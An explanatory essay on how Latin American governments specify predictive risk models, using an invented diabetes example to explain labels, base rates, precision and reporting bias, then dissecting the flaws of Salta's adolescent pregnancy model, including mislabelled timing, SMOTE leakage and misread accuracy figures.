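# Specification failures in Latin American public sector prediction systems

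## How a government specifies a prediction system

Governments in Latin America have used statistical models to predict which girls will become pregnant, which children will come to harm, which households are poor, where crimes will happen and which pupils will leave school. Many of these tools are predictive risk models, which use information an agency already holds about a person, usually in administrative files, to score the chance of a future event. Officials use the score to decide whom to visit, investigate or help first. The province of Salta in Argentina built one of these models for adolescent pregnancy, and Chile built one for children at risk. In several of these systems, the main fault lay more in the specification than in the statistical technique. A specification is the full statement of what a system is to do: its aim, what it predicts, the data it learns from, how its makers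 judge it and what officials may do with the result.

The data came from social registries, databases in which a government records each household's members, schooling, work, housing and income to decide who may enter which programme. The World Bank's *The evolution of social registries in Latin America and the Caribbean* traces them from Chile in 1976 to Paraguay in 2021, with most starting in the 2000s and 2010s. After the COVID crisis the registries of Chile and Costa Rica covered more than 80 percent of the population, and Colombia's covered everyone. Peru's covers over 70 percent, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *For whom the social registry tolls*, while in most of Central America and the Caribbean coverage is still below 20 percent. Governments increasingly link these registries to other official databases, so a ministry can often describe a household in some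 detail without collecting new information.

Latin American governments turned to prediction systems to decide whom to help first. By the World Bank's count, a quarter of the region's people are poor and a third are vulnerable, and officials have long needed a rule for setting priorities. The Inter-American Development Bank's *30 Years of Social Targeting in Colombia* (2025) describes how Colombia has ranked households for three decades through four versions of a scoring system called Sisbén. Administrators call this kind of tool a targeting instrument. An office that already ranks households by estimated poverty can easily move to ranking people by their estimated chance of some event. But the new ranking requires a record of who later experienced the event, which a registry may not contain.

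### From a policy aim to a letter in the post

An invented example can illustrate all the choices. A health ministry's policy aim is for fewer people to lose their sight or a foot to diabetes that doctors caught too late. The ministry cares about each person's need for early diabetes care, which no database records. This need is the construct, the thing behind the policy that officials usually cannot observe directly.

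The ministry's analysts choose a target variable, the quantity the model will predict, and settle on whether an adult develops diabetes within two years. This narrows the aim because it excludes someone who has had diabetes for ten years, has stopped taking the medicine and badly needs care. Next they need a label, the value of the target recorded for each person in the training data. The ministry cannot test everyone's blood, but its clinics keep files, so the analysts use a diabetes diagnosis that a public clinic entered within the two years. The diagnosis is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of an unmeasured one.

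*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to study choices like these. The team negotiated the problem as it worked, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind, and fitted the question to the available data as much as the other way round. Institutions collect most of their data for their own administration, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out. Health care providers, for example, hold billing records, so widely used models predict a patient's future costs when the aim is to know the patient's needs. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests a check that takes an afternoon: writing down what one would ask an oracle who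 knew the future, then working out how the outcome in the data differs from the oracle's answer, and for whom.

The training population is the set of people whose records the model learns from. Here it is adults who visited a public clinic, but the ministry plans to score every adult in the social registry, including those who never visit one. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of whom to predict for as part of formulating the problem, along with the target and the inputs. A mismatch between the two populations can hide disparities in error rates. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of New York police stops that found no such disparities among the people stopped but significant ones across all the city's residents.

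The analysts also choose a performance measure, the number they use to compare models and decide whether one is good enough. The ministry then acts on everyone whose score is above a threshold. That threshold may be based on the budget (for example, enough money for 10,700 appointments) or on weighing one kind of error against another. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), a guide for the region's policymakers, describes the errors in social policy terms as inclusion, which gives resources to people who do not need them, and exclusion, which withholds them from people who do.

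The last part of the specification is the action, which here is a letter offering adults above the threshold a free blood test and a place in a diet and exercise programme. The specification should include the action because the same score can lead to very different actions, and nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing which one will follow. Liu and colleagues note that American courts use the same predictions of missed court dates to decide whether to jail people before trial and to recommend supervised release, which means counselling in some places and an electronic tag in others.

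### Performance when the event is rare

Suppose the ministry scores 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 will develop diabetes. The base rate, the share of the whole population to whom the event happens, is 1 percent. The model and threshold produce these counts:

| | Develop diabetes | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

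The true positive rate, the share of real cases that the model flags, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent. The false positive rate, the share of people without the event whom the model flags, is 9,900 out of 99,000, or 10 percent. But precision, the share of flagged people who are real cases, is only 800 out of 10,700, or about 7.5 percent. About 12 of every 13 letters go to people who will not develop diabetes. Accuracy is not useful here because a model that flagged nobody would be correct for 99 percent of the population.

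Analysts often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUC. The letters stand for "area under the curve", and the curve, known as the ROC curve, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that produced the table above would have an AUC of about 0.93, if the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width. That is a high figure, and it sits alongside mostly false alarms without any contradiction. The AUC compares one case with one non-case, while the ministry faces 99 non-cases for every case. Writing b for the base rate:

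precision = (true positive rate × b) ÷ (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

If 20 percent of adults were going to develop diabetes, the same model at the same threshold would have a precision of 67 percent, and its AUC would not change.

Statisticians disagree about whether ROC plots are misleading when real cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that they can be, and preferred plots of precision against the true positive rate. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is not misleading. In their simulations, the AUC held steady across base rates, while precision at the same point on the curve dropped from 0.87 to 0.39 when cases went from one in ten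 to one in a hundred. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, add that the area under the precision plot is not generally a better measure for rare events, and that it can unduly reward improvements for subgroups in which the label is more common.

The AUC helps analysts choose between models, but an office that sends letters needs to know the precision at its own threshold and base rate. Whether a precision of 7.5 percent is acceptable depends on what the office does with the predictions. It is more than seven times what drawing names at random would achieve, and a needless blood test takes up one morning. The same precision would be much harder to defend if the tool were used to send investigators to people's homes.

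### Events that nobody records

The ministry knows only which people a clinic has diagnosed with diabetes, but the table assumed that it knows everyone who developed the disease. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for this kind of data, uses diabetes as an example. Medical files list the diseases that doctors found, so a patient with no recorded diagnosis may still be ill.

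Write x for everything the model has on a person. A label can come from a real event that somebody recorded or from a false record, so

P(label | x) = P(event | x) × P(recorded | event, x) + P(no event | x) × P(recorded | no event, x)

If clinics never enter diabetes for someone who does not have it, the last term is zero, which leaves

P(label | x) = P(event | x) × P(recorded | event, x)

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the same identity under the same assumption. A model trained on labels estimates the left-hand side of that identity, but the ministry wants P(event | x).

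Two people have the same 10 percent chance of developing diabetes. One lives in the provincial capital, where clinics diagnose 80 percent of new cases, and the other in a remote village, where they diagnose 40 percent. If the model's inputs distinguish the two places, directly or through other variables, the city resident scores 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and the villager scores 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.07, only the city resident gets a letter. A villager whose true risk is 15 percent scores 0.06 and also gets no letter, despite being 1.5 times as likely to develop diabetes as the city resident.

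Ordinary testing will not expose this. If 1,000 people in the city and 1,000 in the village each have a 10 percent risk of diabetes, 100 in each group develop it, but the clinics record 80 cases in the city and 40 in the village. The model predicted 80 and 40, so its predictions match the records exactly. Passi and Barocas make the general point that when the same process has mislabelled both the training data and the test data, nobody can tell from those data when the model is wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than the other kinds of bias in the literature.

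The harm depends on whether detection rates vary. If clinics caught 60 percent of cases everywhere, every score would be too low by the same factor, the ranking would be right, and dividing by 0.6 would recover the true risks. If detection varies, the ministry can divide by the rate for each kind of person, but it usually does not know those rates. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the task in that case as ill-defined without further assumptions, because a missing label is equally consistent with a low risk of illness and with illness that is rarely recorded. Blood tests on a random sample of residents would distinguish the two, but more clinic files of the same sort would not.

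Adding variables can make a prediction system worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when the label is a proxy, analysts should drop a variable if, given the other variables in the model, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Distance from a clinic might be such a variable, because people who live farther away receive fewer diagnoses but may be ill more often.

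This problem is called reporting bias, the error that arises when officials are more likely to record an event for some groups than for others. It is acute in child protection. Keddell (2019) observes in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* that official data reflect reported abuse rather than its incidence, because much abuse never reaches the authorities, and surveillance and personal bias affect which families come to their attention. The assumption of no false records also fails in child protection because, as Coston and colleagues note, people can make a repeat call to a child welfare hotline when no harm has occurred. When an event is rare, the dropped term for false records can exceed the term for true ones. If 1 percent of children suffer an event, officials record half of those cases, and they wrongly record 1 percent of all other children, then true records cover 0.50 percent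 of the population and false ones 0.99 percent, so about two in three records would be false.

### Whether the label measures the construct

Detection is one way a label can miss its construct. Social scientists discuss the broader problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea into the debate on algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. They stress that it is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it, and they distinguish seven aspects of validity.

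The ministry's label does well on the easiest validity tests. A clinic diagnosis is a plausible sign that someone needs diabetes care (face validity), and it would probably fit accepted findings, such as diabetes being more common among older people (hypothesis validity). The label does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing else, because a diagnosis leaves out patients whose treatment has lapsed and reflects access to a doctor as well as illness. Discriminant validity concerns this mixing of illness and access. If scores followed distance from a clinic more closely than anything about health, the ministry would be measuring access.

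Convergent validity means agreement with other validated measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement can be falsely reassuring, since two scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will agree and share the same flaw. Predictive validity is a stricter test of whether the measure predicts related outcomes that were not used to build it, such as later amputations. It therefore differs from accuracy on held-out data. Consequential validity covers the effects of officials using the measure, including people's tendency to adapt to it, known as Goodhart's law.

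American models that predict medical costs show how these tests work. Insurers and hospitals used them to choose patients for extra care, assuming that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest needs. Jacobs and Wallach draw on research by Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers, who examined one such model and found that only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. The researchers found the problem by comparing the model's predictions with health information it did not use. Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in their actual health. Chile's score, which used separation from the family as a stand-in for harm to a child, could be tested with a similar comparison.

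### Who is at risk and whom the programme would help

A valid label and an honest precision figure would still only tell the ministry who is likely to develop diabetes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that many policy decisions need no more than that. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella needs a forecast. Someone who is considering a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. In their notation a policymaker chooses an action X₀ to maximize a payoff π that also depends on an outcome Y, and the value of a little more action is

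dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct payoff, which depends on the outcome Y, so the policymaker has to predict Y. The second term contains the action's effect on Y, which is a causal question. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one has no effect on rain, and the first term is zero for a rain dance, because dancing doesn't keep anyone dry.

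Their example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation hurts and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who will die soon. Of the patients they studied, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent did. Even in this simple example, they had to check whether the patients most likely to die might also gain most from a new joint. They found that signs of joint trouble, such as physiotherapy and injections, did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

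Kleinberg and colleagues also list, among their prediction problems, finding the highest-risk young people for targeted interventions, but this fits their scheme less well. A programme for young people, like the ministry's diet programme, exists to change what happens to its participants, so its benefit depends on the causal term. Suppose the ministry has 1,000 places. Among older adults with long-standing weight problems, 30 percent would develop diabetes without the programme and 28 percent with it. Among younger adults, the figures are 12 and 6 percent. Ranking by risk gives the places to the older group and prevents 20 cases, whereas giving them to the younger group would prevent 60.

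Liu and colleagues define the two rules using Y(0), the outcome without the programme, and Y(1), the outcome with it. Targeting on risk selects people for whom the expected value of Y(0) is high. Targeting on benefit selects people for whom the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is large in the right direction. They accept that a government may choose the risk rule because it believes it owes most to those in the worst position, however much the programme helps them, but they ask it to say so openly and let people debate it.

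The evidence partly supports the risk rule as a second-best option. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that targeting on risk tends to do better than allocating places at random. In simulations with a more accurate estimate of who benefits, targeting on benefit did better than targeting on risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of the result. However, real datasets often lack the information needed to estimate the benefit for each kind of person. A better ranking also helps only if staff use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the most effective programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

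Past programmes also distort risk estimates. If clinics have already been sending some patients to diet classes, and the classes work, the records will show that those patients did not develop diabetes. A model trained on these records will score similar people as low risk and pass over those the classes would help. Coston and colleagues describe the same problem in child welfare, where a model can screen out families likely to benefit from services because earlier families like them received services and did well. A ministry that has never run its programme has no data on its outcomes. At first it can rank people only by risk or by guessing who will benefit, unless it assigns some places at random and compares the results.

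## Salta: what the pregnancy model was trained to predict

Salta, a province in northern Argentina, has 83.4 births a year per 1,000 adolescents, compared with 64.9 in the country as a whole, according to *Innovando en Políticas Públicas de Salud*. In March 2018 the province's Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft announced a model to predict which girls would become pregnant and another to predict school dropout. They called the system the Technology Platform for Social Intervention, according to WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022).

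Three weeks later the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, claimed on a popular television programme that the pregnancy model could identify, some five or six years ahead, the names and addresses of girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers (translated in Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023, *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*). The label in the model's data was whether a girl was pregnant, or had ever been pregnant, when a fieldworker surveyed her household. The data did not show whether she became pregnant in the five years that followed.

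### The survey and the model

Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, told researchers from the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit, that fieldworkers had collected most of the data in 2016 and 2017 in low-income areas in the south-east, east and west of the city of Salta. They went from house to house with mobile devices. CETyS (2021), a technology research centre at Argentina's University of San Andrés, quotes Abeleira as saying that fieldworkers took data only if the head of the household signed a consent form. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) reports that the survey covered just under 300,000 people, of whom 12,692 were girls and young women aged 10 to 19.

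According to Hagerty and colleagues, the dataset recorded each girl or woman's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, neighbourhood, the number of people in her household, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant. Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft partners with Argentinian Province to predict teenage pregnancies and school drop-outs* (2021) mentions up to 80 variables, in categories such as health, employment and housing. Perhaps the larger number describes all the data available to the ministry's system, and the shorter list describes the file that the modeller used.

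Journalists reported, and technical reviewers later confirmed, that the ministry had apparently collected nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. It also sought no information from boys or men. A question about sex education at school might not have distinguished well between girls, because Salta did not provide comprehensive sex education until 2018, despite a 2007 national law. Contraceptive use would have varied much more, and it is the most direct cause that a health service can influence. A dataset that describes only girls can link pregnancy only to the characteristics of girls and their homes. Feminist Internet Research Network's *Not My AI* (2022) objects that this blames the girl. It is also a statistical limitation, since the age and behaviour of a partner or abuser presumably affect the outcome a good deal.

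Public knowledge of the modelling comes almost entirely from one post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Facundo Davancens, a developer at Microsoft, published it in November 2017, and in May 2018 El Cronista described it as the only known document on the system. Davancens wrote that he had used Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service and a dataset of more than 200,000 residents of the city, including more than 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19. His count of girls and women is close to the one in Pedace and colleagues, but his total number of residents is lower.

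The algorithm was a boosted decision tree. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a girl is over 15 and then whether more than five people live in her home, to sort records into small groups of similar cases, and gives each group a score. Boosting builds many trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The method suits tables of survey answers, and the choice of algorithm was not the problem here. But if analysts let the trees grow detailed enough, the trees can effectively memorize individual records, which matters below.

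The model produced a list of people with a probability of pregnancy for each. Names and addresses were not inputs to the model and served only to let the ministry find the girls. Two girls who gave identical answers got identical scores, even if their lives differed in other ways.

The training population also did not match all the places where officials meant to work. The survey data came mainly from poor districts of the provincial capital, but Abeleira also spoke of using the system in rural areas. His brother Carlos, the minister, described data collection in a vast area whose 35,000 inhabitants were mostly Wichí, an Indigenous people. It is unclear whether the ministry ever ran the pregnancy model on those communities. If it did, the relationships the model learned from city neighbourhoods might not have held there, and a variable such as hot water in the bathroom would have been of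 little use where hardly anyone had it.

### One label for very different events

The policy aimed to prevent teenage pregnancy, and the label counted every pregnancy from age 10 to 19 as the same event. SENAF (2021), Argentina's national secretariat for children, points out that Argentine law divides this range into three stages: childhood up to 12, adolescence from 13 to 17, and youth from 18. A pregnancy before age 13 is by definition the result of abuse. *Llegar a Cero* (2025), by the United Nations Population Fund's Argentina office (UNFPA Argentina), reports that about 7 in 10 pregnancies at ages 15 to 19 are unintended, and 8 in 10 among girls under 15.

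So the label put an abused 11-year-old in the same class as a 19-year-old woman who had wanted a baby. If national proportions held in Salta, about three in ten pregnancies in the older group were intended, and a government probably should not count those as failures of prevention. For the youngest girls, predicting pregnancy amounts to predicting that someone will rape them. The useful information would be about the people around the child, but the dataset recorded only the size of her household and one adult's schooling.

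The ministry could have set a narrower target by asking whether a pregnancy was intended, restricting the model to, for example, ages 14 to 17, and leaving suspected abuse to child protection staff. Each of these choices would have left fewer positive cases to learn from, which may be why a modeller would prefer the broader target. No public document gives the ministry's reasons.

### Forecasting from a single survey

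The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires examined the GitHub post. Its *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) is an English version of a statement that CETyS dates to 12 April 2018, the day after Governor Urtubey appeared on television. The laboratory found "serious technical and conceptual errors", including the use of data that could not be used to answer the question.

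The difference is easiest to see when the two quantities stand next to each other. The label lets a model estimate

P(pregnant by the survey date | answers on the survey date)

while the governor claimed to know

P(pregnant within the next five or six years | answers today, no pregnancy so far)

LIAA concluded that the system could at best determine whether an adolescent was or had been pregnant. The ministry already had this information for the girls in the survey.

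The two probabilities can differ widely depending on a girl's age. As an invented example, suppose that no girl in a neighbourhood becomes pregnant before she turns 15, and that in each year from 15 to 19, 5 percent of those who have never been pregnant become pregnant. A girl who has just turned 13 then has a 1 − 0.95⁵ chance, or about 23 percent, of becoming pregnant before she turns 20. But no 13-year-old in the survey has been pregnant, so a model that fits the survey well gives her a score of zero. Among women who have just turned 19, 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, have been pregnant, and the model gives all of them that score. A 19-year-old who has never been pregnant has a 5 percent chance of becoming pregnant before she turns 20. The model ranks her far above the 13-year-old, who has more than four times her risk and whom a prevention programme would want to reach early.

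The input variables have the same timing problem. The fieldworkers recorded household conditions on the day of the visit, which for many of the positive cases was after the pregnancy. A baby adds a person to the household. A young mother may have moved in with her partner's family, in another neighbourhood, with or without hot water. A model could appear accurate by using these traces of a past pregnancy, but a girl of 12 who will become pregnant at 17 does not have them yet. This is a form of data leakage, which means training or testing a model on information that would be unavailable when it makes a real prediction. LIAA made the general point that a girl's circumstances five or six years earlier would probably have been very different.

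Poverty persists, so conditions today are some guide to conditions five years ago, which partly supports the ministry's approach. An analyst who used only the 19-year-olds in the survey, and only characteristics that do not change after childhood, could learn roughly which kinds of girls in that generation had become pregnant. But the only such characteristics on the short list of variables are ethnicity, country of origin and perhaps disability, and ranking girls by these would amount to little more than a group stereotype. The ranking would also assume that today's 12-year-olds will live as today's 19-year-olds did.

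The claim required longitudinal data, meaning records of the same people at different times. Fieldworkers would need to survey girls of 12 or 13, then return five or six years later to ask whether they had become pregnant in between. Analysts would train the model on the early answers and later outcomes, then test it on girls kept out of training, preferably from a later year group. They would also need to trace girls who had moved away, because those who are easiest to find again may differ in risk from the rest.

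The five-year outcome for a girl surveyed in 2016 would not exist until 2021, so nobody could have checked a five-year forecast built on this survey by April 2018. The only possible way around this was to link the survey to older records from schools, clinics or welfare agencies and reconstruct what officials knew about each girl in 2011. El Cronista reported that the programme did process information from the national social security agency and the Ministry of Social Development, but LIAA found no data behind the published model other than the household survey.

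### Near-copies in the test data

The laboratory's technical objection was to how Davancens had measured performance. Girls with a past or current pregnancy were a minority in the dataset, and algorithms often do poorly on a rare class, since they can get most records right by ignoring it. Davancens therefore used SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), a standard method that makes artificial records for the rarer class until the classes are closer in size.

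In its usual form it takes a real record x from the rare class, picks a similar record x′ from the same class, and creates a new one somewhere between the two:

new record = x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If one girl who has been pregnant is 16 and lives in a household of four, a similar girl is 17 and lives in a household of six, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic girl is 16.25 and lives in a household of 4.5. The algorithm treats her as another positive case. This is acceptable within the training data and gives the trees more positive cases, but it adds no new information about the world.

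The order of the steps caused the error. According to LIAA, Davancens went through them like this:

1. He took the full dataset, with its few positive cases.
2. He used SMOTE to add synthetic variants of the positive cases.
3. He divided the enlarged dataset at random into a training part and a test part.
4. He trained the model on the one and measured its performance on the other.

After step 2, each real girl with a pregnancy belonged to a small family of nearly identical records. Step 3 scattered each family across both parts. Suppose a family has five members, the real record and four variants, and each record has a 70 percent chance of going into training and a 30 percent chance of going into the test. Take one that has landed in the test. It has no relative in the training data only if all four of the others landed in the test too, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. The chance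 that it has at least one relative in training is

1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.9919

or about 99 percent. With a single variant for each real girl the figure would be 70 percent. If 10 percent of the girls had been pregnant, and the analyst wanted equal numbers in both classes, each family would need nine records, and practically every positive record in the test would have a relative in training.

A model can do very well on such a test without having learned anything general. LIAA illustrate this with a system that is given only each girl's first and last name. Nobody can predict pregnancy from a name, but if near-copies of the same names appear in both parts of the data, the system can memorize which names had a pregnancy in training and match them in the test. In combination, the actual inputs can identify a girl much as a name does. Few girls will share the exact profile of a 16-year-old of Argentine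 origin in the El Milagro neighbourhood, without disabilities, with hot water in the bathroom, four other people at home and a head of household who finished school. A tree detailed enough to isolate that profile will classify its near-copies correctly, but it will have no copy to match when it classifies a girl from outside the dataset.

The correct procedure is to split the data first and apply SMOTE only to the training part, so that the test set contains only real girls in their real proportions. This would have taken Davancens a few minutes. Someone had already reported a very similar problem on the GitHub page when LIAA spotted the mistake. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy from the reported results, so it could have been somewhat worse than claimed or useless.

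How much this matters for the ministry's own model depends on whether it was the model in the post. The post ended by thanking the ministry and Microsoft, and journalists connected it to the governor's statements. Luciana Ferrer, one of the researchers behind the LIAA statement, was more cautious. She told El Cronista that if the ministry had used the published method, there was an error, and that this was not a matter of opinion. She also thought that careful work could produce a better system. The ministry could have answered this particular objection by publishing a corrected test, but that test would still have used the same survey and the same label.

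### Pregnancies that the survey missed

A corrected test would also have compared the predictions with what families told fieldworkers. Many families hide a teenage pregnancy, and some pregnancies end in a clandestine abortion, so the survey probably captured a larger share of pregnancies in some social groups than in others. LIAA considered this problem "key and insurmountable". It is reporting bias, as with the diabetes that rural clinics fail to diagnose, but here the people concerned often have good reasons to keep the pregnancy from being recorded.

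At the time of the survey, in 2016 or 2017, Argentine law allowed abortion only after rape or when the pregnancy endangered the woman, and a 2012 provincial law narrowed these exceptions in Salta. Congress did not legalize abortion up to the fourteenth week until December 2020, so a truthful answer from a girl who had ended a pregnancy could mean telling a government fieldworker about something illegal. Ferrer, quoted by the Feminist Internet Research Network, added that access to safe abortion depended on social position, and that elsewhere the subject was taboo and a girl would hide it in an interview.

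The survey's design could have made concealment worse, because an adult, the head of the household, gave consent and would therefore know about the interview. That adult might be the abuser, or someone who protected him, if a girl was pregnant through abuse. In May 2018 the case of a ten-year-old in Salta whose stepfather had raped her became national news. UNFPA Argentina says statistics on such violence are lacking because it usually happens without witnesses. Some girls would also have answered no in good faith because they did not know they were pregnant. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* ("The paediatrician told me I was pregnant"), UNFPA Argentina's 2026 study of adolescents in Salta who went through an unintended pregnancy, takes its title from a remark of this kind.

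If some families hide more pregnancies, perhaps because they are more religious or more afraid of officials, and the model can distinguish them by ethnicity or neighbourhood, it will underestimate their daughters' risk. This affects the scores in the same way as for the villagers in the diabetes example.

LIAA's worry about "certain sectors of society" applies less directly to the contrast between rich and poor, because the ministry surveyed mainly low-income areas. The training data included few or no well-off girls, so the ministry could not use the model to learn whether poverty raised the risk of pregnancy or by how much. The model could only rank girls within poor districts, and if the ministry scored only the households it had visited, every name on the resulting list would come from those districts. A critic could reasonably call the list stigmatizing, and an official could reply that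 the ministry was looking for girls where it expected the most need, but neither could settle the matter with these data.

The reporting problem was perhaps a little easier to solve than LIAA suggested. Pedace and colleagues note that official statistics for 2017 count 4,914 births in the province to mothers under 19. A birth is much harder to hide from the state than a pregnancy, so connecting the ministry's survey to birth records would have given it a more reliable label, though it would have missed every pregnancy that ended before birth. The model would then have been predicting teenage motherhood rather than teenage pregnancy, and the ministry would have had to say that motherhood was what it meant to prevent.

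### What 86 percent could mean

Urtubey spoke of a girl who is 86 percent predestined, which sounds like a probability for one person. Abeleira instead claimed a precision of almost 90 percent in a pilot test in the provincial capital. In everyday Spanish, as in English, "precision" can refer to almost any measure of how often a model is right. The 86 percent could be the share of all girls whom the model classified correctly, the share of pregnancies it found, the share of flagged girls who had a pregnancy, or one girl's score.

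These can differ enormously. The following example is hypothetical and does not use Salta's results. Take 1,000 girls and suppose that 10 percent of them become pregnant, that the model finds 86 percent of those, and that its false positive rate is 15 percent:

| | Pregnancy | No pregnancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 86 | 135 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 765 | 779 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

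The model's precision, the share of flagged girls who become pregnant, is 86 out of 221, or about 39 percent. A flagged girl is almost four times as likely as the average girl to become pregnant, which could be useful to a health service, but she is still more likely not to become pregnant. With these error rates, a flagged girl would have an 86 percent chance of pregnancy only if about 52 percent of all the girls became pregnant. Overall accuracy is 85 percent, compared with 90 percent for a model that flagged nobody.

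SMOTE can make the confusion worse, because it changes the base rate in the data. If an analyst tests the same model on a file that SMOTE has balanced, with as many positive as negative records, the precision is 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.15), or 85 percent. Someone who balanced the data before splitting them, as Davancens did, could mistake such a figure for the chance that a flagged girl in the real population would become pregnant. The figure resembles the governor's number, but that may be a coincidence, and no public document shows how he arrived at his number.

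Training on balanced data also shifts individual scores, because the model behaves as if half of all girls had been pregnant. If the real share is 10 percent, the analyst has to divide the odds by nine to correct for this. A score of 86 percent, or odds of about 6.1 to 1, then becomes odds of about 0.68 to 1, or a probability of about 41 percent. Even the corrected score would describe past or current pregnancy. To show that it held for future pregnancies, the ministry would have had to follow girls with that score and count how many became pregnant.

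At the March launch, according to the transcript LIAA reproduced, the governor said that 397 children out of 3,000 would "inexorably" leave school, and separately that the government had to go and look for almost 500 girls. CETyS later gave the first figure as the number of adolescents at high risk of pregnancy, apparently mixing up the two models.

The 15 percent in the example comes from a September 2018 study by Juan Ortiz Freuler and Carlos Iglesias for the World Wide Web Foundation. Eticas Foundation, citing the study, calls it the pregnancy model's false positive rate but then explains it as the share of the whole sample wrongly labelled as high risk. A false positive rate is instead the share of girls without a pregnancy who are wrongly labelled as high risk. Among the 1,000 girls above, that gives 15 percent of 900, or 135 false alarms. If 15 percent of the whole sample were false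 alarms, there would be 150, and precision would fall from 39 to 36 percent.

In the example, the chance that a given alarm is false is 61 percent. The 15 percent figure is a different measure on either definition, though a reader could easily mistake it for that chance. Because the label came from the survey, a false positive is a girl whom the model flagged but the fieldworkers had recorded as never pregnant. Some of those girls may have hidden a pregnancy, and others may have become pregnant later.

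The copying error probably distorted this figure less than the others, because SMOTE made variants only of the girls with a pregnancy. It would mostly have inflated the share of pregnancies that the model appeared to find. If the true share were 50 percent instead of 86 and the false positive rate were the same, the model would find 50 of the 100 pregnancies in the example and still raise 135 false alarms, for a precision of 27 percent.

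## Salta: a forecast without a stated use

How much a false alarm would have harmed a girl in Salta depends on what officials did once they had her name, which they never clearly explained. Pedace and colleagues found that the province did not specify how staff would approach a girl, which protocols they would use, how they would follow up or whether anyone would measure the effect.

### What officials planned to do

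The most direct official answer came from Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, in an interview that Diario Uno published the day after Governor Urtubey's television appearance. Abeleira spoke of "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When the interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives, particularly condoms, he replied only that his team gave the results to the relevant departments. That is a reasonable answer from someone who runs the technology, but the province never said what those departments would do with the names.

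Officials never explained what the predictions were for, though they did explain the platform's case files. In an interview in September 2017, six months before the launch, Abeleira and his brother Carlos, the minister, told the news site El Efete that the platform was for monitoring individual cases, drawing up personal plans for problems such as child undernutrition, and sharing data with others they did not name. Hagerty and colleagues quote the journalist's description of a demonstration in which Abeleira clicked on a house and a list of its babies, children and pregnant women appeared. He then opened a file at random, which belonged to a pregnant 16-year-old and showed her schooling, the water she drank, and the treatments she had received and still needed. A caseworker could use such a file to notice that she had missed an appointment, but that requires only a record of who is pregnant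 now, not a forecast.

Luciana Ferrer, one of the LIAA researchers, raised this problem early. She warned in El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* that deciding what to do with the result was not trivial and that misusing it would be very dangerous.

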